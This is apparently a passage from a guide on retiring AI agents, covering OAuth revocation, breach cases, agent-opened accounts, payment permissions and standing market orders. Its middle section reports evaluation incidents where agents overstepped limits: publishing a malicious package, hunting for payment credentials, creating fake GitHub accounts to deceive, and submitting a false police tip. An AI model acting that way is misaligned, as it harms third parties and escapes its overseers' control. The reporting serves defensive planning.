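Google Workspace administrators can find third-party apps under "API controls" in the security section of the admin console, search for an app by its identifier and revoke its access. In early 2026, intruders used Google Workspace OAuth tokens from the company Context.ai to get into the internal systems of the hosting company Vercel, according to Trend Micro. Vercel published the identifier of the app involved so that administrators elsewhere could check whether their own staff had authorised it.

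Microsoft Entra, which manages an organisation's accounts and apps, lists apps under "Enterprise applications". An employee can let an app reach data that the employee can reach (user consent), or an administrator can give it access on behalf of everyone in the organisation (administrator consent). Each app's permissions page lists the two separately. Permissions that let an app work with no user signed in always need administrator consent. Removing one employee's consent does not affect access that an administrator has approved, so anyone retiring an agent should check both kinds of consent.

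Several kinds of access don't appear in either company's list:

- **Personal accounts.** If an employee let the agent connect an app to a personal Gmail account, only the employee can see that grant.
- **API keys.** An API key is a long string that someone copies from one service's settings and pastes into another's. This involves no consent page and creates no OAuth grant.
- **Grants at other services.** The reporting app's permission is on record at the shop platform. Google and Microsoft had no part in it.

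The tea company therefore has to check the connected apps and API keys at each service it uses, including any accounts the agent opened itself. It could make this easier by restricting who can consent to new apps. Wes recommends treating consent for important accounts as a delegation of authority rather than leaving it to one busy user. If an administrator has to approve every new app, the approvals also provide a list of apps that may later need to be removed.

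### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce. In 2025, an intruder stole the tokens for these connections.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then entered the cloud system that ran Drift and took the OAuth tokens stored there. With a customer's token, the intruder could, without a password, send requests to that customer's Salesforce account as if from Drift.

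*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Revoking Drift's tokens would not cancel those passwords and keys, so the victims also had to find and replace every one in the stolen records.

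Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report by The Hacker News. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the breach may have affected companies that had not yet come forward.

Several parties had to act to end Drift's access:

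| Credentials | First known misuse | Who ended them |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | 8 August | Salesloft and Salesforce, on 20 August |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | 9 August | Google, on 28 August |
| Tokens for other services | Not stated | Salesloft, by about 5 September |
| API keys | Not stated | Each customer, at each connected service |

The Salesforce tokens worked for 12 days after the first theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them two days after the last theft that Larsen and colleagues report, so the intruder may already have finished.

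The email tokens remained valid for longer because nobody knew at first that the intruder had them. In its first notice, Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates that notice to 20 August. Eight days later, Google found that the intruder had used Drift Email's tokens to read mail in a very small number of accounts.

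Salesloft later cancelled the affected OAuth tokens by changing the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services. It could not cancel API keys that customers managed themselves, so those customers had to look up their connections in Drift's settings and revoke the key at each connected service. A deployer retiring an agent also has to revoke access at each service, but may not have a settings page that lists the connections.

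### Klue, 2026

A similar attack in June 2026 hit Klue, whose software gathers information about its customers' competitors. Klue had connections to customers' accounts at nine services, including Salesforce, Google Drive and Slack. Huntress (2026), one of the customers that lost data, reports that the intruder got in through a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and later abandoned. BetaKit, a technology news site, reports that the credential dated from a limited pilot in 2022, which means it still worked after about four years.

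Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes the credential as a GitHub personal access token, a kind of password for programs, and says that investigators did not find out how the intruder got it. The intruder used the token to add code to Klue's software, and this code collected customers' OAuth tokens.

Klue responded much faster than Salesloft had. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) puts the first activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue says it replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. Datadog dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June. Salesforce disabled the Klue app on 17 June, according to SecurityWeek.

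Even this was too slow to prevent the theft. The intruder used scripts to copy records in bulk, so a day was enough. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reports that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected. Klue would probably have avoided the attack if it had revoked the prototype's credential when it abandoned the prototype.

Huntress also warns that revoking a connection may not be enough after such a theft. An existing session can continue after the connection is revoked, so Huntress recommends considering whether to end all active sessions at the affected services.

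### What standard revocation leaves open

RFC 7009 requires services to let apps revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends the same for access tokens. A revoked token is supposed to stop working immediately, although the RFC acknowledges that the change may reach some of a service's servers later than others.

If an app revokes a refresh token, a service that can revoke access tokens should also cancel those issued under the same grant. If the app revokes an access token, the service may leave the refresh token in place, and the app can then use it to get a new access token.

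Services apply these rules differently:

- At the email-sending service Resend, revoking a refresh token ends the whole grant, according to Resend's *Revoke Token*.
- At the printing service ezeep, nobody can revoke an access token, so one may keep working for up to an hour, according to ezeep's *Token Revocation*.
- At Ping Identity, which makes sign-in software, revoking a refresh token cancels every token from that grant. But if the same user has made several grants, someone has to revoke each separately, according to Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke*.

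Access tokens are harder to revoke because some are self-contained. The computer that holds the data can check such a token without contacting the computer that issued it, so it may keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires. If an app replaces an hour-long token each time it expires, the current token has half an hour left on average when the company revokes the grant. The reporting app needs a token only for its nightly run, so if the company revokes its grant at midday, the last access token has probably already expired.

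A successful reply to a revocation request is also weak evidence that the token was revoked, because the service sends the same success code for a token that was invalid to begin with. If someone at the tea company miscopied the agent's token, the request would appear to succeed and the real token would keep working.

The request must include the token, and the service checks that the token belongs to the app making the request. The tea company's owner has wiped the server, so the owner probably can't send a valid request and would have to remove the agent's access through the email provider's settings instead.

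RFC 7009 does not cover work that a service accepted before the revocation, so the provider might still send an email that the agent had scheduled for the next morning. The standard also does not cover anything an app created while it had access. For example, revoking the credential that the intruder used to add a guest user to Salesloft's GitHub account would not necessarily remove that user.

### A proposal to revoke everything at once

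*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a revocation request that names a user instead of a token. A company's sign-in system or a security tool could send it to each service the user has connected. A service that accepted the request would have to revoke all of the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before issuing new ones. The draft recommends revoking access tokens too, but does not require it because self-contained ones are so difficult to revoke.

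This request would help an owner who has lost the agent's tokens. It would work best if the agent had its own account. If the agent had used the office manager's, the request would also disconnect all the manager's own apps.

The service's success code means only that revocation has begun. The latest version adds an option for the service to send a message when revocation is complete, through a separate system for sharing security events. These requests would not cancel API keys or delete stored workflows.

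Parecki's proposal is not yet an internet standard. The draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes these standards.

### Checking that access has stopped

Even a completion message from the service that issued the tokens would not prove that the agent can no longer act. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before passing its requests to a tool. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the permission, so it must receive notice of a revocation before it can block the agent's requests.

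Liu and colleagues set up two receivers, each of which passed revocation notices to four of eight gateways. They cut one receiver's link to its gateways and then revoked the permission. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice. Of 225 test actions, 112 went to the four gateways that had not received the notice, and all 112 took effect. The same happened in each of 30 rounds.

The share was almost half because of how Liu and colleagues divided the actions between the gateways, so it does not indicate how often revocation fails in practice. But the result does show that a stored notice can be useless. In a further test with a live agent, normal delivery blocked all 31 requests the agent made after the revocation. With the fault, 344 requests got through and made 145 changes to files and databases.

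Liu and colleagues propose a stricter definition of complete revocation:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W), for every gateway g in G(e)

Here, e is the permission, W is the observation period, G(e) is the set of gateways that might accept the permission, and ∧ means "and". C0 means the issuer has recorded the revocation, C4 means the gateway has confirmed it is blocking the permission, and C5 means no forbidden action took effect through that gateway during W. The definition covers only the gateways that have been listed and the period that has been observed.

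The tea company can't inspect the shop platform's internal systems, but after revoking the reporting app's grant, somebody could check the platform's log the next morning to see whether the app has copied the customer records again. For an app that runs once a month, they would need to wait a month.

### What happens to triggers that use the grant

Revoking a grant often stops a trigger without deleting it, as with the tea company's Monday reorder. In the Drift incident, an unusually detailed example, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, although investigators had found no misuse there.

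According to Clari/Salesloft, automation rules that depended on updates from Salesforce stopped running, and so did scheduled imports of Salesforce reports. Automations triggered by email replies or meetings continued. Most of Salesloft's AI agents also kept working, using other sources and the data they had copied before the disconnection. When Salesforce restored the connection, Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile the two sets of records before turning data exchange back on.

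| Service | When the permission ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph | Notices may continue for a while, then pause | The subscription, until it expires |
| Power Automate | Runs that need the connection fail, and Microsoft may turn the flow off after 14 days | The flow, which somebody can turn on again |
| Salesloft, disconnected from Salesforce | Automations that need new Salesforce data stop | Those automations' settings, and other automations that keep running |

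A deployer who revokes a grant before deleting triggers may lose the access needed to find or delete them.

Revoking the reporting app's grant would stop it from taking more of the tea company's records, but the app's maker would still have the customers' details from every earlier night. The company would have to ask the maker to delete them. Until then, the app could keep sending sales reports based on the old records, and someone at the company who saw a new report might reasonably think the revocation had failed.

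## Accounts that agents open on outside services

The tea company's agent opened a trial account with a shipping software vendor eight days before the owner switched the agent off. It signed up with its own email address, a password it had made up and the company's card number. The reporting app's grant was at least on record at a shop platform where the company is a customer, but nobody at the company knows about the shipping account.

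### How an agent signs up

Most sign-up forms are meant for people, but an agent using a browser can fill them in. It types a name, an address and a password, then opens the confirmation email and follows the link. Some services also text a code to a phone. The deployer may have given the agent a mailbox and a phone number, or the agent may look for free ones. South warns that agents working through a browser bypass the controls companies place on APIs, so a company that approves every new app connection may still have no control over sign-up forms.

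An agent that works through an API usually gets stuck if it has no account. In WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026), the company, which sells sign-in software, describes the usual outcomes: the agent gives up, or it asks its user to stop work, create an account and paste in an API key. WorkOS proposes that services instead publish a file called auth.md with instructions that any agent can follow. WorkOS's *auth.md* documentation offers three ways to register:

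- The company that provides the agent vouches for the user. If the user consents, the provider signs a statement addressed to that one service, which checks the signature and issues a credential.
- The agent gives the user's email address. The service emails the user a link to a page showing a six-digit code, and the user reads the code back to the agent. The service issues a credential once the agent has sent the code.
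- The agent registers anonymously and immediately gets an API key with limited permissions. A person can claim the account later with an emailed code, and the service then changes the key's permissions.

A provider that has vouched for the user can later notify the service that it has withdrawn its statement. The email method ties the account to a person only if a person reads the mailbox. The tea company's agent reads the support mailbox, so if it gave that address, it could open the link and supply the code itself.

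Anonymous accounts are the most likely to be lost. They start without an email address, and claiming an account requires a token that the service gave the agent at registration. If the owner wipes the server before anyone claims the account, the token is lost too.

These methods are new. According to mdskills' *What is auth.md?*, auth.md had two launch partners, Cloudflare and Firecrawl. De Campos and Engida's *Agent Auth Protocol* proposes another standard, which is still a working draft. A third, the IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), is also a draft. Under it, the agent signs each request, and the service decides what to allow based on the agent's identity. Signing would replace API keys, so agents would leave fewer keys behind.

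The Model Context Protocol has an older form of automatic sign-up, which lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. South criticises it for creating large numbers of anonymous clients. These registrations identify programs and are not customer accounts, but they can be just as hard to trace to an owner.

### Cases from 2026

There is little public evidence of agents opening accounts. The best-documented cases come from security tests in which testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so they show what agents can do but not how often they do it in ordinary work.

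Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 was asked to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model found instructions for the company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

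Publishing on PyPI requires an account with an email address, and the first email providers the model tried required a phone number. The model looked for a free number, then for money to buy one, including by trying to use credentials for online payment processors. None of this worked. Eventually it found a free, disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and opened the PyPI account. The search for a mailbox and a phone number took up roughly a quarter of the run's 1,881 actions, according to the timeline in Anthropic's later assessment.

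Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so it was online. PyPI's security systems removed it, but Anthropic learned of the account only in July, when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents opening accounts in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts at a hacking exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project on GitHub. According to the technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent created one GitHub account to submit the code and a second to pose as another person endorsing it. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone.

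The agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An account can therefore be useful to other agents after the agent that opened it has stopped.

AISI found out when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The accounts were on GitHub's computers, so stopping the runs did not close them. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created and helped remove what the agent left behind.

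OpenAI reports that in the same tests, its model GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside companies that direct internet traffic or make private machines reachable from the internet. AISI treated this as unsanctioned, partly because the accounts were real and the task did not require them.

Evidence from outside such tests is weaker. Claw Times, a news site about agents, reported that Jack Luo's agent had created a dating profile for him, apparently without his consent, and that the dating site published it without verification. Claw Times also reported a case in which the developer wanted the agent to sign up. The company ClawBank announced in May 2026 that its agent had formed a corporation, obtained a tax number and set up a US bank account without human help. ClawBank sells services for agents and had an interest in the publicity.

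### Why the accounts are hard to find

When an agent signs up for an outside service with an email address and a password, the company's own identity system, such as Microsoft Entra, has no record of the account. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes analysis on software identities, warns that sending agents through sign-up forms meant for people also makes it harder to tell who an account belongs to.

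The agent's own logs are usually the best record, if somebody kept them, but searching them can be difficult. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a fourth incident because its automated search overlooked some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. For the second review, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and used a model to examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The tea company would have far fewer logs to search, but its owner deleted everything.

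Monitoring an agent while it works may not help much, because opening an account is rarely harmful in itself. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run and questioned the model partway through, it replied that registering its throwaway account was not the harmful act. A monitor that looks for attacks would have even less reason to flag an agent signing up for a shipping trial.

The mailbox that the agent used is the other good place to look. Most services send a welcome message or a request to confirm the address, so searching for words such as "welcome", "verify" and "trial" should find many of the accounts. The company would also use the mailbox to get into those accounts, since services normally send password-reset links to the address on file. Deleting a retired agent's mailbox as routine cleanup could therefore lock the company out of them.

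### The trial account, day by day

The tea company's trial lasts 14 days, and the owner shuts the agent down in the middle of it.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent opens the trial, and the seller emails a welcome message to the agent's mailbox |
| 8 | The owner switches off and wipes the server, which held the only copy of the password, and deletes the agent's mailbox |
| 11 | The seller emails a reminder that the trial ends in three days, and the message bounces |
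| 14 | The trial becomes a paid plan, and the seller charges the company's card |

Between day 8 and day 14, the company could cancel for free, but nobody there knows the account exists. The first sign of it is a charge on the card statement from a seller nobody recognises.

The company then has to get into the account. The agent's address was on the company's mail domain, so an administrator can recreate it, request a password reset and sign in. This takes a few minutes once somebody works out which address the agent used. If the seller also sends codes to a phone number that the company has given up, the reset may not be enough.

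If the agent had used a disposable mailbox, as Mythos 5 did, the company could not recreate the address. It would have to convince the seller's support staff that it owned an account opened under an address it had never seen, and the card number might be its only evidence. Some disposable mailboxes are open to anyone who knows the address, so a stranger might be able to reset the password before the company did.

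### Four remedies and their costs

The deployer can require the agent to use addresses on a domain that the deployer owns, and route all messages to a mailbox that a person keeps after the shutdown. At the tea company, the reminder on day 11 would then have reached somebody. The domain is cheap, but the company has to keep paying for it and reading the mail for as long as any of the accounts exist. If the domain lapses, its next owner can receive the password resets. Anyone who can read the mailbox can also take over most of the accounts. The mailbox will not reveal accounts that the agent opened anonymously or with another address.

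A credential vault is a protected store for passwords and keys, kept off the agent's server. If the agent had saved the shipping password there, the owner could have signed in on day 8 and cancelled. Somebody has to set up the vault and control who can open it. A break-in would expose every credential at once, as the theft of Drift's stored tokens did. The vault also depends on the agent saving each password. Comparing the vault's contents with the welcome messages in the mailbox would show which passwords the agent had missed.

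With single sign-on, the agent signs in to outside services through the company's identity system, so an administrator can cut off its access to all of them in one place. South recommends combining this with SCIM, a standard that lets a company create and remove its users' accounts at other services automatically. This works well for services the company has already chosen. But many sellers include single sign-on only in their more expensive plans, and setting it up for each service is a lot of work for a two-week trial. Blocking the agent's sign-in also doesn't cancel a subscription, so the shipping seller could still charge the card on day 14.

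The deployer can also forbid the agent to open accounts. A written instruction is easy to give but unreliable. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The model was already in the middle of an attack, so an agent doing office work might comply more often. Still, an instruction given once, at the start of a six-month job, seems a weak safeguard.

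A written ban may also omit something that matters. In another Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that it never reached the police. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the submission. The model had not opened an account, but submitting a shipping company's "request a quote" form might open one even if the form never mentions accounts.

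Letting the agent reach only approved websites is a much stronger ban. AISI is adding finer network controls to its hacking tests, and Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. With this restriction, a purchasing agent cannot look at a new supplier's website until somebody approves the site, and an employee has to open every account by hand. NHI Mgmt Group warns that where agents have no approved way to register, developers make one-off exceptions, which usually outlast the need for them.

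For a company with twelve employees, the mail domain is probably the best place to start, because it works even if the agent keeps no records. The company could add a narrower ban that lets the agent open free accounts but requires an employee to enter any card details. The agent would then have had to ask for the card on day 0, and somebody could have put the trial's end date in a calendar.

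## Recurring payments and open market orders

On day 14, the shipping software seller charges the tea company's card without asking anyone, because the agent agreed to this when it opened the trial. The company's warehouse rent, by contrast, is sent by the bank each month on an instruction that the agent entered in the company's online banking.

### Payments the bank sends and payments the merchant takes

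The warehouse payment is a standing order, in which the payer tells its bank to send a fixed amount to a named account at regular intervals. With a direct debit or a stored card, the payer gives the merchant permission to take money, and the merchant starts each payment.

| Payment | Who holds the instruction | Who sets the amount | Where the payer can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | The payer's bank | The payer | At the bank |
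| Direct debit | The merchant, and in some countries the payer's bank too | The merchant | At the bank or with the merchant |
| Stored card | The merchant or its payment processor | The merchant | With the merchant, or by asking the card issuer to block the charges |

Standing orders are the easiest to find because the bank lists them with their next payment date, even before the first payment. British banks also list direct debits. In the euro area's main direct debit scheme, the merchant keeps the signed permission, and the payer's bank may not learn of it until the merchant collects a payment. If an agent agreed to an annual direct debit under this scheme, the deployer could find no trace of it in the bank's records for months.

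That scheme has two safeguards against forgotten permissions. The payer can reclaim a payment within eight weeks without giving a reason, and a permission lapses if the merchant collects nothing for 36 months. The separate scheme for payments between businesses doesn't include the eight-week refund.

A stored card is harder to trace because the card issuer has a record of past charges but no schedule of future ones. Some banking apps do list merchants that have stored the card.

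Cancelling a payment does not normally end the debt behind it. If the tea company cancels the standing order, it still owes rent under its contract with the warehouse, which may add late fees or refuse to release the tea. If the company instead gives the warehouse notice and moves out without cancelling the standing order, the bank will keep sending rent because it does not know about the contract. The company therefore has to end the contract and the payment separately.

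### Why a new card may not stop the charges

If the owner doesn't recognise the shipping seller's charge and asks the bank for a new card, the seller may charge the new card the following month.

Visa and Mastercard both run services that pass new card details to merchants. When a bank replaces a card, it can send the new number and expiry date to the network, and participating merchants that stored the old card can get them. Many merchants instead store a token, which is a substitute number that the network links to the card. After a replacement, the network can link the same token to the new card, so the merchant doesn't have to change anything.

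These services exist because most people want their insurance and phone service to continue when a card expires. Not every bank or merchant takes part, and some banks let cardholders opt out, so a replacement card stops some charges, but the owner can't tell in advance which ones. It is safer to ask the issuer to block the seller and also to cancel the plan with the seller, which may have its own cancellation procedure.

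### Limiting what an agent can spend

The company could have avoided most of this by giving the agent a virtual card, which is a card number that the issuer creates for a particular purpose. The issuer can cap the total, set an end date or restrict the card to one merchant. A single-use card stops working after one payment. If the agent had opened the shipping trial with a card whose limit dropped to zero after the initial check, the charge on day 14 would have failed. The seller might still have sent a bill, since a declined card doesn't cancel a contract either.

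Payment companies are now designing permissions specifically for agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, is now developing further, uses signed permissions called mandates. For a purchase that the agent will make when the user is absent, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes this process:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate containing limits on what it may buy and how it may pay.
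2. A screen run by conventional software, with no language model involved, shows the limits to the user. If the user approves, the software signs the mandate, which also names the agent's cryptographic key.
3. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it writes a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase and signs it with its key.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and the limits before the payment goes through.

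One set of limits covers repeated payments. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user can set a maximum for each payment (M), a total budget (B), and a maximum number of payments (N). If the agent has already made k payments that add up to S, a new payment of amount a passes only if:

a ≤ M, and S + a ≤ B, and k + 1 ≤ N

Suppose the tea company's agent pays the warehouse under a mandate with M = £450, B = £5,000 and N = 12, and has made six payments of £400. It has spent £2,400, so £2,600 of the budget remains. Six more payments at the maximum would come to £2,700, so the budget is the tighter limit and the agent can spend at most £2,600 more. The calculation holds only if whoever checks the payments keeps an accurate record of the earlier ones.

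The budget, the number of payments and the mandate's expiry are optional, so a monthly mandate with none of them could continue indefinitely. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its examples last one hour.

Unlike a standing order, an AP2 mandate requires a new signature from the agent's key for every purchase. This helps the deployer because no purchases go through while the agent is off. If the tea company wiped the only copy of the key, the mandate would be useless. As with the agent's refresh token, a backup copy would still work, up to the mandate's limits.

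AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker because it assumes nobody can fully prevent outsiders from manipulating a language model with hidden instructions. Its protection against spending one mandate twice looks too weak for that assumption. The agent must not sign overlapping purchases under the same mandate, but payment companies may reject such purchases without being required to.

### Which permissions the deployer can revoke

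AP2's core specification has no procedure for revoking a mandate. The accompanying documentation recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates, so the tea company's owner would have deleted the management tool along with the agent.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft standard for proving what a user authorised, relies on short expiry times. A permission for an agent to shop on its own lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signature on a particular payment lasts about five minutes. The standard's overview does not mention revocation. The payment checks can enforce amounts and approved merchants, but not a product's brand, colour or size, which are only descriptive. An agent with a leftover permission could therefore buy the wrong product from an approved merchant for up to 30 days.

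Visa provides a cancellation request, *Cancel a Purchase Intent*, in a system it is still piloting. The request requires the identifier that Visa issued when the agent registered the purchase, details of the device, and evidence that the user's identity was verified. In Visa's example, the evidence comes from the cardholder's passkey, a credential stored on a personal device. An owner who had wiped the server might still have the passkey but not the identifier. CyberSource, a payments company owned by Visa, describes the request as a way to abandon a purchase before the payment credentials are used, so it may not help afterwards.

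Stripe's version is a shared payment token, which lets one seller charge a customer's payment method without seeing the card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent sets a maximum amount and an expiry, and can revoke the token at any time, after which the seller can't create a payment with it. Stripe notifies both sides of the revocation. *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, also from Stripe, includes fields for when and why the token stopped working, which the deployer can save as evidence. The example token in that document allows $10 and lasts one day.

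The maximum amount on a payment token may apply to a recurring period rather than the token's lifetime. Pre-release documentation for one of Stripe's software libraries includes an interval after which the limit resets. A token with a £100 limit that reset every month could cost £1,200 over a year, so anyone listing leftover permissions should record the interval as well as the amount.

An agent's payment permissions may keep working after the user removes the saved card. *Remove Cards*, from the agent payments company Crossmint, warns that deleting a card only prevents new permissions, and that existing ones work until they expire. To stop them immediately, the user has to revoke each one or end them all by deleting the agent's registration.

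| System | How to end a permission early | When that takes effect | When it ends otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | No procedure in the core specification | Not applicable | At its expiry, if it has one, or once the agent has used up its limits |
| Mastercard, draft 0.1 | None in the overview | Not applicable | After 24 hours to 30 days |
| Visa, pilot | Send the purchase identifier and proof of identity | No stated time | No stated time |
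| Stripe, private preview | Revoke the token from the agent's side | The seller can't create a payment once the token is revoked | At the expiry the agent set |
| Crossmint | Revoke the permission or delete the agent | Immediately | At its expiry |

If a company might have to retire an agent in a hurry, a permission that someone can revoke from a separate account seems better than one that expires within a month. A short expiry is still useful for forgotten permissions, but neither measure recovers money already paid out.

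### Orders that wait for a price

The tea company's open order at the currency broker is a good-til-cancelled order. It has no payment date and stays open until it executes in full or somebody cancels it. An ordinary day order expires when that day's trading ends.

Many stockbrokers cancel good-til-cancelled orders after a fixed period, commonly between one and six months, though some trading services set no limit. Brokers usually hold these orders. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, stopped accepting them in 2016, so brokers keep them in their own systems and send them to the market when appropriate. A deployer therefore has to look for them at the broker.

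An order that waits for months can outlast the conditions it was written for. Suppose an agent has offered to buy 100 shares at $90 each while they trade at $120. The company then splits each share into two, and the price falls to about $60 although the value of the business has not changed. If the broker did not adjust the order, it would execute immediately.

In this situation, American rules generally require brokers to adjust an open buy order to 200 shares at $45, which keeps both the $9,000 total and the intended discount. A reverse split, which combines shares, normally cancels open orders instead. Rules differ for other kinds of order and in other countries, so anyone who finds an old order should check whether its price and size still make sense.

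A change in the tea company's plans can affect its currency order, though a split can't. Suppose a dollar costs 79p when the agent places an order to buy $150,000 at 74p to pay an overseas grower. The owner then switches the agent off and pays the grower another way. Four months later the dollar falls to 74p, and the broker spends £111,000 of the company's money on dollars the company no longer needs.

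The company can sell the dollars, but buy orders like this execute when the price is falling, and the price may keep falling. If the company sold at 72p, it would get back £108,000 and lose £3,000, before the broker's fees. The larger problem for a business with twelve employees might be paying the month's wages while the money was in dollars.

Cancelling the order takes a moment if the owner can sign in to the broker. The owner should wait for confirmation, because the order may execute before the cancellation reaches the market. A large order can also execute in parts, so the broker may have bought some of it even if the status is "cancelled".

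### Exchange controls for lost clients

Professional traders have long faced a similar problem. Their programs may have hundreds of orders open when a connection fails, and other traders can exploit any outdated prices. Some exchanges therefore cancel a client's orders when they lose contact with the client.

*Cancel On Disconnect*, from the digital asset exchange Bluefin, describes one method, which is to cancel all of a trader's open orders if the exchange detects a disconnection, including one within its own systems. Bluefin says this lets traders offer better prices and larger amounts because they worry less about losing control of their orders.

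Another method is a timer. Despite its title, *Cancel on Disconnect*, from the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, describes a countdown that runs whether or not the client is connected. The client sends a request with a timeout in seconds and must keep sending new requests to restart the countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, Kraken cancels every order in the account. Kraken suggests a 60-second timeout, reset every 15 to 30 seconds. BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* uses the same timeout in its example, reset every 15 seconds.

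Suppose a client uses a 60-second timer, resets it every 20 seconds, and then fails:

| Time | Event | When the timer will run out |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The client starts the timer | 10:01:00 |
| 10:00:20 | The client resets it | 10:01:20 |
| 10:00:40 | The client resets it | 10:01:40 |
| 10:00:47 | The client fails | 10:01:40 |
| 10:01:00 | No reset arrives | 10:01:40 |
| 10:01:20 | No reset arrives | 10:01:40 |
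| 10:01:40 | The exchange cancels all the client's open orders | The timer is off |

The orders stay open for 53 seconds after the failure. If the client had five orders, each to buy $10,000 of a currency, and two executed in those 53 seconds, the exchange would cancel the other three. The client would still own the $20,000 of currency it had bought.

The formula for Microsoft Graph subscriptions also applies here. On average, orders outlast the client by the timeout minus half the reset interval, which is 60 − 10 = 50 seconds, with a range of 40 to 60 seconds. The client can miss two resets in a row without losing its orders, but the third would arrive just as the timer ran out.

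An agent that trades occasionally could use a longer timer. Kraken accepts any timer under 24 hours, so an agent that checks its orders once an hour could set the timer to two hours. Its orders would last an average of an hour and a half after the agent stopped, compared with months for a forgotten good-til-cancelled order.

A timer can detect that a program has frozen even if its connection stays open, but this depends on which program sends the resets. If the developer has a small separate script send them, the script may keep the orders open long after the agent has stopped, much as an intermediary can keep renewing a Gmail watch.

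After the timer runs out, Kraken leaves it off until the client sets it again, so a client that restarts and places orders before setting it has no protection. Kraken also recommends turning the timer off before scheduled maintenance, because an active timer will cancel every order when trading resumes. With the timer off, a client that fails during maintenance would leave its orders open.

Chainstack, which gives developers access to blockchain networks, documents a similar timer at the trading platform Hyperliquid. The timer can trigger only ten times a day, so a client with an unreliable connection could use up all ten triggers early in the day and have no protection until midnight UTC. Chainstack also advises developers to remove the scheduled cancellation when they stop a program on purpose. This suits a trader who wants the orders to stay open, but a deployer retiring an agent should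 cancel the orders before removing the timer, or let the timer run out.

### When cancelling does harm

A timer that makes an exchange cancel all of a client's open orders can also cancel a hedge, which here is an order meant to offset a possible loss on an investment the client holds. The client then keeps the investment without that protection.

Suppose an agent owns $50,000 of a digital currency. It has a stop-loss order, which sells the whole holding if the price falls by 5%, and another order to buy $30,000 more if the price falls by 10%. The agent fails, and overnight the price falls steadily by 20%. Ignoring fees, and assuming each order executes at its set price:

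| | Without a timer | With a timer |
|---|---|---|
| The original $50,000 | Sold after a 5% fall, losing $2,500 | Still held after a 20% fall, losing $10,000 |
| The order to buy $30,000 | Executes, then loses about $3,333 | Cancelled, losing nothing |
| Total loss | About $5,833 | $10,000 |

The timer prevents an unwanted purchase but increases the overall loss by about $4,167. If the agent had owned nothing and placed only the buy order, the timer would have saved it $3,333. Whether the timer helps therefore depends on what the client already owns, but a rule that cancels every order applies regardless.

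Since Kraken's timer covers one account, a deployer could keep protective orders in a separate account without a timer. These orders would stay open after the agent stopped, so somebody would have to add them to the inventory and decide when to close them together with the investments they protect. Exchanges built these timers for traders who expect to reconnect within minutes, but a deployer who is shutting an agent down permanently has time to review each holding first.

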